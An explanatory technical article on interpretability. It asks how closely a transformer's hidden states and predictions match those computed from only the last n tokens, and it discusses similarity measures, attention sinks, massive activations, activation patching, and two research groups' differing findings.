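# How much of a transformer's computation is captured by short n-gram context

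## What would it mean for a model to use only its last few tokens?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Older statistical language models used n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. A trigram model, for example, predicted the next token from the two before it and ignored everything earlier. Current transformers can take in many thousands of tokens, but their internal state at a given token often resembles the state they would have had after only the last few. Anyone trying to explain what the network computes would want to know how close this resemblance is and whether it extends to the model's predictions.

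### From tokens to a prediction

A model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, and a vector for each token, called its embedding. It replaces each token of the text with its embedding and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs one vector per token position, called the hidden state. The model in *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, and 32 layers.

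Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward network, both of which add their output to the vector already there (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). A hidden state is therefore the sum of the token's embedding and everything the layers so far have added at that position. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces the name to the fact that a layer adds to its input rather than replacing it. The current token's embedding stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, which is one reason to expect a hidden state to be closely related to its own token.

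The feed-forward network processes each position separately, and attention is the only operation that mixes information between positions. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) builds its analysis on this fact. For each token, each of the block's several attention heads computes a set of weights, summing to one, over that token and the tokens before it. The head then takes a weighted sum of transformed hidden states from those positions and adds it to the current token's state. The state at token i therefore depends only on tokens 1 to i, so anything it contains about the rest of the text came from earlier tokens through attention.

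Many models also place a beginning-of-sequence token (BOS), which has no meaning of its own, before the text. An attention head's weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to fetch still has to put its weight somewhere, and models learn to put it on the first few tokens. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) calls these tokens attention sinks and reports a catastrophic drop in performance when a model can no longer attend to them. Researchers who cut a text down to its last n tokens therefore keep BOS at the front, without counting it towards n. Otherwise, they would be measuring the effect of losing the sink along with the effect of losing the context.

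After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by the unembedding matrix to get one score (a logit) for each vocabulary entry. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the network to lower its cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next. Using natural logs, the loss at a position is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01.

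Cross-entropy compares a prediction with the text. To compare two predictions with each other, researchers use the KL divergence. For distributions p and q over the vocabulary it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. If the next token were drawn from p, the KL divergence would be the average extra loss from predicting with q instead of p. On actual text, the change in loss can differ from the KL divergence. A model with a shortened input might predict some tokens worse and others better, so that its average loss hardly changes even though many of its individual predictions do.

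### The approximation in symbols

Let $h_l(\dots)$ stand for the hidden state after layer l at the last token of whatever sequence is in the brackets. The approximation is then

$$h_l(\mathrm{BOS}, t_1, \dots, t_i)\;\approx\;h_l(\mathrm{BOS}, t_{i-n+1}, \dots, t_i)$$

The left side is the full-context state. The right side is the truncated-context state, which the same network produces when given only BOS and the last n tokens. It depends on the current token alone when n = 1, on a bigram when n = 2, and on a trigram when n = 3. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) use an approximation of this form in *Tokenized SAEs*, a paper on sparse autoencoders, which are small networks for breaking hidden states into interpretable parts.

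The approximation is exact in two cases. When n = i, no tokens are removed, so the two sides are equal. Before the first layer, the hidden state is just the token's embedding, so n = 1 is enough (ignoring any position vector the model adds). In all other cases, the error comes from attention, which can bring in information from before the cut in two ways. The current token may attend directly to a token before the cut, or to a token after the cut whose hidden state already contains information from earlier text. Truncation removes both routes because the network recomputes all n hidden states using only the last n tokens.

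Judging ≈ requires a measure of similarity between vectors. The approximation can also be better at some layers than at others, and for some kinds of token, such as word fragments, than for others, such as full stops. Any answer is therefore incomplete without the layer, n, the kind of token and the similarity measure.

In probability theory, a process is Markov of order k if its next symbol depends only on the k most recent ones. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses order-k approximations as baselines because a language model might predict a sequence well from recent tokens alone, without tracking the hidden process that generates it.

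### Three claims

The statement that a transformer mostly uses short context can mean any of the following:

1. On a truncated input, the model produces nearly the same hidden state.
2. On a truncated input, the model makes nearly the same prediction.
3. A table of n-gram counts from a corpus makes nearly the same prediction as the model does with the whole text.

If we count each word and the comma as one token for simplicity, the invented sentence "The password is heron, and the bearded locksmith whispered that the password is" has fourteen tokens. A competent model given the whole sentence should assign a high probability to "heron" as the next token.

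If we cut the input to its last three tokens, "the password is", the hidden state at the final "is" may change very little. In both runs the token is a verb, its subject is "password", and a complement has to follow. But the prediction would change, because nothing in the short input points to "heron" and the model would have to predict words such as "incorrect" or "not" instead.

A small change in the final hidden state can change the prediction a lot, because each token's score is the dot product of that state with the token's unembedding vector. Ignoring the normalisation that most models apply before the unembedding, suppose the final hidden state has length 100 and truncation removes a component of length 10, at right angles to the rest. That component is about 1% of the squared length, and the cosine between the two states is about 0.995, so by most standards the approximation is excellent.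 But if the missing component points exactly along the difference between the unembedding vectors of "heron" and "incorrect", and that difference has length 1, the gap between their scores shifts by 10. This changes the odds between the two words by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Squared error and cosine miss this effect because they treat all directions alike, while the prediction depends heavily on a few.

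Agreement at a middle layer guarantees even less. Suppose the two states at "is" were identical halfway up the network. The layers above could still attend to "heron", ten tokens back, in the full run but not in the truncated run, so the predictions could differ. Only exact equality at the last layer would guarantee the same prediction, since the prediction depends only on that state.

Dooms and Wilhelm write in a companion post, also titled *Tokenized SAEs*, that n-gram states are a suitable approximation in squared error but do not achieve a similar loss or accuracy. Conversely, two states might give the same next token but differ over what comes later in the text, since Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *Future Lens* that a single hidden state contains usable information about tokens several places ahead.

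An earlier point in the sentence, just after "locksmith", illustrates the difference between a truncated input and a table of counts. A model given only the last three tokens, "the bearded locksmith", would probably predict "who" or a verb such as "said". Adding the opening clause about the password should not change this prediction much, so the truncated and full predictions roughly agree here.

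A count-based n-gram model works differently. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, defines its prediction as a ratio of counts in the training data. For three tokens of context a, b, c, the probability of a next token v is

$$q(v \mid a,b,c)=\frac{\#(a\,b\,c\,v)}{\#(a\,b\,c\,*)}$$

where the asterisk stands for any token. If "the bearded locksmith" never occurs in the corpus, this is zero divided by zero. The usual remedy is to back off to a shorter context, but on the web "locksmith" by itself is often followed by "services" or "near", which is no help in a story. The transformer has no such trouble with an unseen phrase. It can draw on what its training data contained about tailors and blacksmiths, and about beards. So the model on three tokens may match the model on the whole text where the counts for the same three tokens do not.

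The counts become sparse quickly as n grows. With a vocabulary of 32,000 there are about a billion possible bigrams and 33 trillion possible trigrams. An estimate that ignores the structure of the language has to sample all possible contexts, and *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) points out that their number grows exponentially with n. The claim about counts is therefore the most demanding of the three in practice. It does hold for some contexts, and Nguyen explains why it should. The more often a context occurs in the training data, the harder cross-entropy training pushes the model's prediction towards the ratio of counts for that context.

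By convention, the n in a count-based n-gram model includes the token being predicted, so a 4-gram model conditions on three tokens. The fair comparison for a transformer that sees only the last three tokens is therefore a 4-gram table, not a trigram table.

### A short input is not a short attention window

Another way to restrict a transformer is to keep the full text but limit how far back each attention step can reach. In sliding-window attention, a token can attend only to itself and the w − 1 tokens before it. Setting w = 3 does not produce a trigram model, because stacked layers can carry information forward from tokens outside the window.

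Take the invented sentence again, with w = 3. In the first layer, the final "is" can attend to "the" and "password", which lie up to two tokens back. In the second layer it attends to the same two positions, but what it finds there are hidden states, and the state at "the" has by now taken in the two tokens before it, "whispered" and "that". Information from four tokens back can therefore reach "is". Each further layer adds two more. In general, DeLise and Cromelin write the reach after l layers as

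$$R_0=0,\qquad R_{l+1}=R_l+(w-1),\qquad\text{so}\qquad R_L=L(w-1)$$

With a window of w = 3 tokens and L = 12 layers, information can reach the current position from up to 24 tokens back. "Heron" is ten tokens back, so information about it could reach the final "is" after five layers. A network given only the last three tokens as input could never recover the word, however many layers it had. A sliding-window model is an n-gram model with n = w, where n counts input tokens, only if it has a single layer or a window of one token. Reproducing the state of the twelve-layer model exactly would require the last 25 tokens, including the current one.

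Jiang and colleagues calculate that Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens, has a theoretical span of about 131,000 tokens. They multiply the window by the number of layers, which gives only 32 tokens more than L(w − 1).

This is an upper limit on how far back information could come from, and useful information may not travel that far. The MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the effective reach is on the order of w regardless of depth, because distant information is diluted at every step and the running sum favours what is already at a position. That seems a reasonable correction to the figure for Mistral, but limiting attention to a window is still not equivalent to truncating the input.

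DeLise and Cromelin tested the difference by giving five models a secret code followed by filler text, then asking for the code as a choice among four answers. When the models recomputed everything from the last 512 tokens and the code lay just outside them, average accuracy was 24.4%, no better than guessing. When the models instead kept a rolling store of 512 positions, computed while the earlier text was still available, some of the stored states carried the code forward after its own entry was gone. Accuracy then ranged from 32% for the smallest model to 100% for the largest.

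### Why the answer matters for interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a network's internal states represent and how it uses them. A hidden state that could depend on anything in the preceding ten thousand tokens is hard to explain. If it depended only on the current token, a table with one row per vocabulary entry could list every possible state, and the token would explain each one. Dooms and Wilhelm build such a table into a sparse autoencoder, so that the rest of the autoencoder can represent what the current token does not account for.

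A complete table of longer n-grams is infeasible, but some n-grams are far more common than others. Dooms and Wilhelm show many in OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages, that are more than a million times as likely as the baseline, so a table of common n-grams could partly substitute for a complete one. Whether it would explain anything important depends on which of the three claims holds. If a table reproduces 99% of a hidden state but misses the part that encodes "heron", it doesn't explain the model's behaviour.

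Even n-gram rules that matched a model's predictions well would not fully explain them. Nguyen distinguishes describing a prediction from explaining it. We can describe a prediction by finding, after the fact, some n-gram rule that gives a similar distribution. To explain it, we would also have to say in advance which rule the model will follow in a given context, and why.

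## How is the approximation measured?

Measuring the approximation requires no training, only a model whose hidden states researchers can read. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on BOS and a whole text, and save the hidden state at every position after every layer. These are the full-context states.
2. Choose a position i and a number n. Run the model on BOS and the n tokens that end at i, and save the last position's state after every layer. These are the truncated-context states.
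3. Compare the two states at each layer.
4. Repeat for many positions, many texts and several values of n, and plot the typical similarity against the layer.

Step 2 gives the model a fragment that may begin in the middle of a sentence or word. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, argue that such fragments are valid input for most large models. Developers usually join all the training documents into one long sequence and cut it into chunks of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, so a chunk can start anywhere in a document. Every chunk also trains the model on short contexts, since the model predicts the second token from one token, the third from two, and so on.

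Cífka and Liutkus also point out a way to save computation. A hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so one run on a ten-token fragment gives the results for every n from 1 to 10, with the result for each n at the nth token. They use this method for predictions, but it works equally well for hidden states.

### Similarity and error

Let h be the full-context state and g the truncated-context state at the same token and layer. Their cosine similarity is

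$$\cos(h,g)=\frac{h\cdot g}{\|h\|\,\|g\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The vectors' lengths don't affect it.

Raw cosine can be misleading because hidden states often share a large component regardless of the text. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the average cosine between the last hidden states of different prompts is about 0.8 in Pythia and about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral, all open model families, and changes little from layer to layer. In Pythia, a raw cosine of 0.8 between h and g would therefore not be evidence of a good approximation, since two unrelated prompts score as high on average.

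Mean-centred cosine similarity corrects for this. Researchers subtract the layer's average hidden state μ from both vectors, then take the cosine of h − μ and g − μ.

Squaring a cosine gives the share of the squared length of h that g can account for after the best possible rescaling:

$$\min_a \frac{\|h-a\,g\|^2}{\|h\|^2}=1-\cos^2(h,g)$$

Normalised squared error allows no rescaling. It is the squared distance between the two vectors divided by the squared length of h:

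$$E=\frac{\|h-g\|^2}{\|h\|^2}$$

Dooms and Wilhelm use this formula to grade the output of their sparse autoencoders. In the centred version, the denominator becomes the squared length of h − μ. The numerator stays the same, because subtracting μ from both vectors does not change the distance between them.

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose both states contain the shared mean, of length 10, and the same part for the current token, of length 3. Each state also has its own context part, also of length 3, and all the parts are orthogonal. The squared length of each state is then 100 + 9 + 9 = 118, and their dot product is 100 + 9 = 109. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the state of an unrelated token, which shares only the mean with h.

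| Measure | Truncated-context state of the same token | State of an unrelated token |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 109/118 ≈ 0.92 | 100/118 ≈ 0.85 |
| Centred cosine | 9/18 = 0.5 | 0 |
| Centred squared cosine | 0.25 | 0 |
| Raw normalised error | 18/118 ≈ 0.15 | 36/118 ≈ 0.31 |
| Centred normalised error | 18/18 = 1 | 36/18 = 2 |

A centred error of 1 is no better than ignoring the text and using the mean for every token, even when the raw cosine is 0.92 and the raw error is 15%. When the two centred states have equal length, the centred error is 2(1 − centred cosine), so the truncated state improves on the mean only if the centred cosine is above 0.5. At 0.5 the truncated state still contains some information about h, because halving its centred part would reduce the error from 1 to 0.75.

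Squared cosine measures the share of information that two states have in common if truncation leaves the context part empty. In the example, a truncated state made up of only the mean and the token part would have a centred cosine of about 0.71 and a squared cosine of 0.5, which matches the token part's half of the centred squared length. But a network given a short input still computes something from it, so the truncated state has a context part of its own. The plain cosine of 0.5 then gives the shared half, and the squared cosine of 0.25 is too low.

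An alternative is to average a token's full-context states over many texts, which would largely cancel the parts that come from the differing contexts. Dooms and Wilhelm mention this method in their companion post but did not test it rigorously.

The choice of mean also affects the result. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares hidden states of words extracted in several ways, and subtracts a separate mean for each model, layer and extraction method. Subtracting separate means for full and truncated inputs would likewise remove any constant offset between their hidden states. This is reasonable for testing whether the two states carry the same information, but too lenient if the truncated state has to replace the full one inside the network, where the offset could affect later layers.

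### Controls

A control measures how similar two states would be without the supposed explanation. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the final hidden state of each of 38,000 prompts with the state the model produces for BOS followed by that prompt's last token. As a control, they compared the same final state with the state for BOS followed by the prompt's first token. Both single-token states contain whatever all states share, so only the gap between the two similarities can be attributed to the last token. In the table above, that gap is 0.07 for raw cosine and 0.5 for centred cosine.

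The first token comes from the same text as the last one, so the two may share a language or a topic. Using a token from another text would remove this link as well. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) uses squared cosine to estimate how much of a word's representation comes from the preceding context, and it gets its baseline by comparing mismatched items.

Dooms and Wilhelm also checked which single-token state in the whole vocabulary was closest to the full-context state. If the right token's state is the closest among tens of thousands, the shared mean cannot be the reason, because all the candidates have it.

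The n = 1 result is a useful control for longer fragments. If the similarity is 0.9 both with the last five tokens and with the current token alone, the other four tokens add nothing to it, and the high similarity may only reflect the current token's embedding persisting in the residual stream.

### Why BOS has to stay

Running a model on a single token t alone gives a very unusual vector for t's state in many models. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few individual numbers in the hidden states are enormous. They call a number a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of the hidden states. In Llama-2-7B, the largest is around 2,600, while the median is 0.2. Massive activations occur in this model at the first position and at the first full stop or newline, always in the same two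 of the 4,096 dimensions. In GPT-2, they occur only at the first position.

These massive activations contain almost no information about the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest one in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their averages, perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) stayed at 5.47 on the WikiText corpus. When they set four of the activations to zero, perplexity became infinite. They conclude that the model uses massive activations as fixed biases.

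Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found that zeroing massive activations harms some models far more than others. Perplexity on WikiText rose from 9 to more than 6,000 in Llama-3.2-1B but only from 6.4 to 7.1 in Gemma-2-9B.

The key states at the first position can also carry little information about which token is there. These vectors help determine how much later tokens attend to that position. *APE* (2025) compared the key states of different first tokens. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their cosine similarity was close to 1.0 at every layer after the first. It was between 0.8 and 0.9 in a Mistral and a Gemma model.

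A token run on its own occupies this first position, where the two largest activations in Llama-2-7B average about 2,557 and 1,507 in magnitude. They give the vector a length of nearly 3,000, compared with 64 for a state with 4,096 values of size 1. Comparing the lone token's state with its state in the middle of a text would therefore mostly compare a constant vector with an ordinary one.

Putting BOS in front solves most of the problem. According to *House of Cards* (2024), putting BOS before a sentence that begins with "Summer" in Llama-2-7B moves the massive activations from "Summer" to BOS. BOS does not trigger them when it comes after the first full stop, so being first matters more than which token it is.

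One comparison used 50 sequences of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large text corpus, to measure how similar the full-context state of each token t was to states computed from only one or two tokens. The state of t after BOS was a much better match than the state of t alone in every model. The state of t after another token, even a random one, also matched better than t alone. So did the state of one fixed, unrelated token after BOS ("Plugin" in GPT-2), with no t in the input. This last result suggests that much of the measured similarity comes from what ordinary states have in common, which is a good reason to use controls.

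In the Gemma models, inputs with BOS did better than inputs with another token in its place. This fits what Owen and colleagues found: Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models have massive activations only when BOS is present, and all the Gemma models they tested predict worse without it.

Truncation can give a token massive activations even when BOS is present. In Llama-2-7B, the first full stop in the input still has them with BOS. A full stop late in a text normally doesn't, but after truncation it may become the first one and acquire them. If its state has norm 64 with full context and 3,000 after truncation, the normalised error for that token is over 2,000. One such token could dominate an average over a thousand others, which is a reason to report medians and show punctuation separately.

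The first position can distort the mean in the same way. In texts of 100 tokens, a single value of 2,557 adds about 26 to the mean in its dimension. Subtracting that mean would then add the same large artificial component to every ordinary state and make them all look alike, so it is safer to leave the first position out.

### Re-running the text or masking attention

Truncation also changes position numbers. With n = 3, the 900th token of a text becomes the third token after BOS. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so the two states would differ even if the 897 missing tokens were irrelevant. Llama and Mistral use rotary position encoding, in which attention depends on the distance between two tokens. The distances among the last n tokens are the same in both runs, and only their distances from BOS change.

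The alternative to truncation is to run the full text and use a mask to stop attention from reaching the earlier tokens. Every token keeps its original position number, but the result depends on the mask. Limiting each token to itself and the n − 1 before it gives a sliding window, which is not equivalent to truncation. Limiting only the final token is not equivalent either, because the representations of nearby tokens still contain information from the whole text.

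To reproduce truncation, the mask must stop all of the last n tokens from attending to anything between BOS and the cut. The cut moves with the target, so each mask is correct for only one target position, and each position needs a separate pass, just as with re-running. Running the short input with the position numbers from the full text gives the same result and takes less compute, where the software allows it.

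Re-running the model on a fragment shows what it would do with no other text, but this removes the earlier content and also changes the positions of the remaining tokens. Masking the earlier tokens, or giving the fragment its original position numbers, removes the content without changing the positions. For GPT-2 in particular, a study that only re-runs the fragment may underestimate how local the hidden states are.

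### Testing the effect on predictions

Activation patching can show whether the remaining difference affects the model's output, which similarity measures cannot. Researchers run the model on one input, replace a hidden state partway through with one from another run, let the later layers compute as usual, and measure the change in the prediction.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* illustrates the method with GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The model should continue with "Mary". If Mary gives the bag instead, it should continue with "John". Nanda runs the second version and copies in one hidden state at a time from the first. In the early layers, copying the state at the giver's name switches the answer to "Mary". Around layers 7 and 8, the information moves to the final token, and from then on the state at that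 token has to be copied instead.

Testing the n-gram approximation requires copying in a truncated-context state. The simplest patch replaces the state at a single position i after layer l. The layers above l can still attend to the other positions, which all have their full-context states, and may recover what the patch removed, such as "heron" in the password sentence. So even if the prediction is unchanged, the last n tokens may not have been enough to make it.

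*Look Before You Leap* (2023) observed this kind of recovery with question-answering prompts. It copied the residual stream from a run on one prompt into a run on another prompt with a different question and text. Patches before layer 13 had no effect on the answer, while patches at late layers replaced it with the first prompt's answer. With patches at the layers in between, the model answered the first prompt's question using the second prompt's text, so the later layers must have retrieved the answer from that text after the patch.

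A stricter test replaces the states at all positions after layer l, each with its own truncated-context state:

$$h_l(\mathrm{BOS},t_1,\dots,t_j)\;\leftarrow\;h_l(\mathrm{BOS},t_{j-n+1},\dots,t_j)\qquad\text{for every } j>n$$

Everything up to layer l now depends only on the last n tokens, while the layers above it can use the whole text. The loss after this patch shows how much the model needs its first l layers to look further back than n tokens. "Heron" would still be in the sentence, and with n = 3 the state at that token could record that "password is" came before it. A later layer could use this record to connect "Heron" with the final "is". The test therefore separates early use of distant text from late use, which truncating the input cannot do.

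In GPT-2, the short runs used for this patch need to keep the original position numbers. If they use their own numbers instead, every replacement state carries the vector for the same position, n, and the later layers lose the order of the words.

Replacing one position at the last layer is the same as truncating the input, because the prediction there depends only on that position. Raising l from the embeddings to the last layer therefore gradually turns the full model into one that receives only n tokens. Patching a single position gives the same two endpoints, but at the layers in between, the model has more opportunities to recover.

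Cífka and Liutkus in effect carried out the last-layer test by running models on shortened inputs and comparing the predictions. No published study appears to have patched truncated-context states into earlier layers, at one position or all of them, and reported the effect on the prediction. Dooms and Wilhelm refer to a "patched version" of GPT-2 small's hidden states that includes only the last n tokens, but they assess it by cosine similarity and don't report a loss.

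Some related experiments suggest that the choice of positions would make a large difference. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) placed learned vectors before a logic problem to change the model's answer, then copied in states from a run without them. In 24 cases with a Gemma model, copying the states at all the prompt tokens at one layer gave a restoration score of 0.786, while copying only the state at the answer position gave 0.012. The copied states are similar to truncated-context states because they came from a run missing the beginning of the input, although the rest of the prompt was complete.

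*Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) replaced all previous tokens' states with random vectors of the same length. On a dataset about capitals, the models tolerated this only when it was done at about layer 20 to 25 or later. Random vectors remove far more information than truncation does, so this result doesn't show whether a truncated state would be good enough at an earlier layer.

Patching can also go the other way, as when Pal and colleagues moved a full-context state into a run on an unrelated short prompt and checked whether the model continued as it would have in the original text. This tests whether the state is enough to produce the original continuation, while patching a truncated state into a full-context run tests whether the model needs the missing context. Nanda considers evidence of sufficiency stronger, but the second test measures the n-gram approximation more directly.

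Both kinds of patch need a measure of the change in output. Dooms and Wilhelm use added cross-entropy, the increase in loss as a fraction of the original loss:

$$\mathrm{CE}_{\text{added}}=\frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}}}$$

If the loss rises from 3.0 to 3.3, the cross-entropy has increased by 10%. Cífka and Liutkus prefer to use the KL divergence from the full-context prediction to the short-context prediction, because the loss depends only on the token that actually came next, while many other tokens may have been plausible.

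*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) used KL divergence because its model passed a knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, too few for accuracy to be a stable measure. KL divergence requires no correct answer, so researchers can compute it at every position of any text. However, it does not show whether a prediction became better or worse, and a low average can hide a few positions where the prediction changes completely.

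## How close are hidden states to those of the last few tokens, layer by layer?

Two groups have run models on only the last few tokens of a text and compared the hidden states at every layer with those from the full context. One found that even ten tokens rarely give a close match, while the other judged three tokens generally adequate throughout the network. They used different models and, more importantly, probably different versions of cosine similarity.

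### How similarity changes with depth

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published the earlier experiment in December 2023 in the post *Do Early Layers Specialise in Local Processing?* The post is the fifth part of *Fact Finding*, a series by Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on how language models recall facts. The team had found that when a name consists of several tokens, the early layers build a representation of the whole name at its last token. Words before the name, such as "Mr" before "Michael Jordan", changed this representation little.

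The team then asked whether the early layers, roughly the first 10% to 20% of the network, process mainly nearby tokens, and whether only later layers use text from more than about ten tokens back. This hypothesis covers all tokens, not just the last tokens of well-known names. It also implies that the early layers do no long-range processing, such as detecting the language of the text. The team found it plausible because a fragment of a long word can be misleading by itself, so it might help to assemble the word before relating it to distant text.

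The researchers took arbitrary prompts from the Pile, cut each one to its last 1, 5 or 10 tokens, and computed the mean-centred cosine between the truncated and full-context hidden states after each layer. The model was presumably Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers and which the team used for its main work on factual recall. Layer numbers start at 0.

With five tokens of context, the median similarity was already below 1 at layer 0. It fell gradually to a much lower level by about layer 10, a third of the way through the network, then changed little until the last layer, where it rose. Even with ten tokens, it was usually not close to 1.

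The team suggests squaring the cosine between two states to estimate how much information they share, so a cosine of 0.9 would mean they share about 81%. If the truncated state has its own context part, as discussed above, the unsquared cosine is the better estimate, which gives 90%.

Even right after layer 0, five tokens gave a much higher similarity than the current token alone, so the first layer must already add a good deal of information about the preceding few tokens. The falling curve therefore can't be explained just by the current token's embedding dominating the early layers and being gradually diluted by later updates.

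The first layer is also where the remaining gap is easiest to explain. Its input consists only of embeddings, so distant text can affect the current token only if the current token attends to it directly. For one attention head, let ε be the share of its weight that falls on tokens before the cut. Let d be the weighted average of what it reads from those tokens, and r the weighted average of what it reads from the others, including BOS. If we ignore the changed distance to BOS, the head's output is

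$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r+\varepsilon\,d\quad\text{with the full text, and}\quad r\quad\text{after truncation,}$$

because the remaining weights must again add up to one. The difference is ε(d − r). A similarity clearly below 1 after layer 0 with ten tokens therefore means that some first-layer heads give noticeable weight to text further back than that.

The team expected to find some long-range processing, because GPT-2 small has a head in layer 0 that attends to earlier copies of the current token. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* describes other first-layer heads that respond to the text more broadly, including one that emphasises keywords. The end-of-text token, which serves as BOS in GPT-2, weakens their effect for about the first 50 tokens, so a ten-token fragment would not show their full effect.

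The rise at the last layer surprised the team, which had expected one over the last several layers. A hidden state determines the prediction at its own position, and later tokens can also attend to it. The team guesses that the prediction often needs only local context and that the longer-range information is there for later tokens, so the model can remove it near the end. This might also explain why the rise comes so late. Later tokens can attend to the output of every layer except the last, so removing the long-range information earlier could harm later predictions.

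### Punctuation and common words fit worst

A long tail of tokens have truncated and full-context states that are much less alike than the median. When the researchers looked at these outliers, punctuation and common words stood out. They then sorted tokens into newlines, full stops, commas, a list of 23 common words, other tokens made up of letters, and everything else.

With ten tokens of context, the groups already differed after layer 0. Similarity was extremely high for tokens made up of letters other than the common words, a group that includes word fragments and less common whole words. It was notably lower for common words and the miscellaneous group, and substantially lower for punctuation. The final "is" in the password sentence is one of the 23 common words, as are "the", "and" and "that".

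The researchers compiled the word list by repeatedly looking for tokens with unusually low similarity and picking out the common words among them, so the group was guaranteed to have a low score overall. The list shows which words the approximation fails on, but it can't be used to test whether common words in general fit badly.

The team offers several explanations, all of them guesses:

- A word fragment needs its neighbours before the model can do much else with it. Many other tokens have a clear meaning by themselves, so long-range processing can start earlier. This is only partly true of punctuation, since a full stop means one thing at the end of a sentence and another in "Mr." or "C.I.A."
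- Truncation may turn an ordinary full stop or newline into a high-norm resting position for attention, like the first full stop in Llama-2-7B.
- Pronouns may keep track of the person or thing they refer to, including its name and attributes.
- Commas sometimes summarise the sentiment of the current clause, which may be longer than ten tokens. Other tokens may summarise longer stretches of text.

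If the resting-position explanation is right, the low score for punctuation is partly an artefact of the method. But it can explain the gap after layer 0 only if the first layer already produces the high norm. If either of the last two explanations is right, the approximation has a real limit, because truncation removes something the model had stored at that token.

Because of these differences, a single average depends heavily on the kind of text. The approximation should be more accurate, at least in the early layers, for a passage full of rare names split into fragments than for plain prose with many function words.

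### The last token stays recognisable

Dooms and Wilhelm compared GPT-2 small's hidden states given only the last n tokens with its hidden states given the full context, to justify building a token table into a sparse autoencoder. They found that the similarity increased with n and concluded that trigrams are generally adequate across the network.

Their larger experiment used 38,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, with the first token as a control. It tested only single tokens but covered several models, including Gemma 2B. In all models and layers, the nearest single-token state in the vocabulary had a very high average cosine similarity with the full-context state, and the last token's own state was often almost as close.

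In every model and at every layer, the nearest single-token state was the last token's own for more than 20% of prompts. This count treats tokens that differ only in capital letters or surrounding spaces, such as "The" and " the", as the same token. Gemma 2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and the other models about 52,000, so a random guess would be right at most a few times in 52,000. For GPT-2 small, Dooms and Wilhelm also report exact matches, which made up 35% to 77% of prompts between layers 5 and 10. When they used a trained vector for each token instead of its single-token state, the figure was 88% to 98%.

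The current token therefore remains easy to identify from the hidden state deep into the network, even though the state there has to be turned into a prediction of a different token. But a token can be identifiable without accounting for much of the state. GPT-2 small's hidden states have 768 dimensions. If the centred single-token states pointed in random directions, the closest of 50,000 of them to an unrelated vector would have a cosine of about 0.16 with it. A centred cosine of 0.2 with the right token's state would then usually make that state the nearest, although it would account for only 4% of the squared length. Real single-token states form clusters of related words, which makes the right token harder to identify, but identifying it still doesn't mean that the approximation is good.

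### Why the two teams reached different conclusions

Dooms and Wilhelm do not mention subtracting the mean, and they use the first token as a control. Both suggest that they worked with raw cosines, which need such a baseline.

A short calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the shared mean accounts for a fraction m of the squared length of both states and is at right angles to the rest. If the centred cosine is c, then

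$$\text{raw cosine}=m+(1-m)\,c$$

For unrelated states, c is about 0, so m is their average raw cosine. For the last hidden states of different prompts, this average is about 0.8 in Pythia and about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral.

| Centred cosine | Raw cosine if m = 0.2 | Raw cosine if m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

With a mean as large as Pythia's, one team could report a centred cosine of 0.5 and the other a raw cosine of 0.9 for the same pair of states. The raw cosine would also change much less across layers. If the centred cosine fell from 0.75 to 0.25, the raw cosine would fall only from 0.95 to 0.85, which is easy to mistake for a strong approximation at every depth.

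This could explain most of the difference in tone, but confirming it would require comparing both measures on the same model. It cannot explain the nearest-state results. GPT-2's position vectors could also have the opposite effect. If Dooms and Wilhelm ran the trigrams with their own position numbers, the similarities they measured would underestimate how much information the states share.

*Everyone Was Right* provides a check without truncation. It runs six Pythia and OPT-BabyLM models, with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on text from 41,095 English sentences. It selects 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, and 49 that occur as both subjects and objects. It compares many occurrences of each word to separate what the word contributes to the hidden state from what its grammatical class and particular context contribute.

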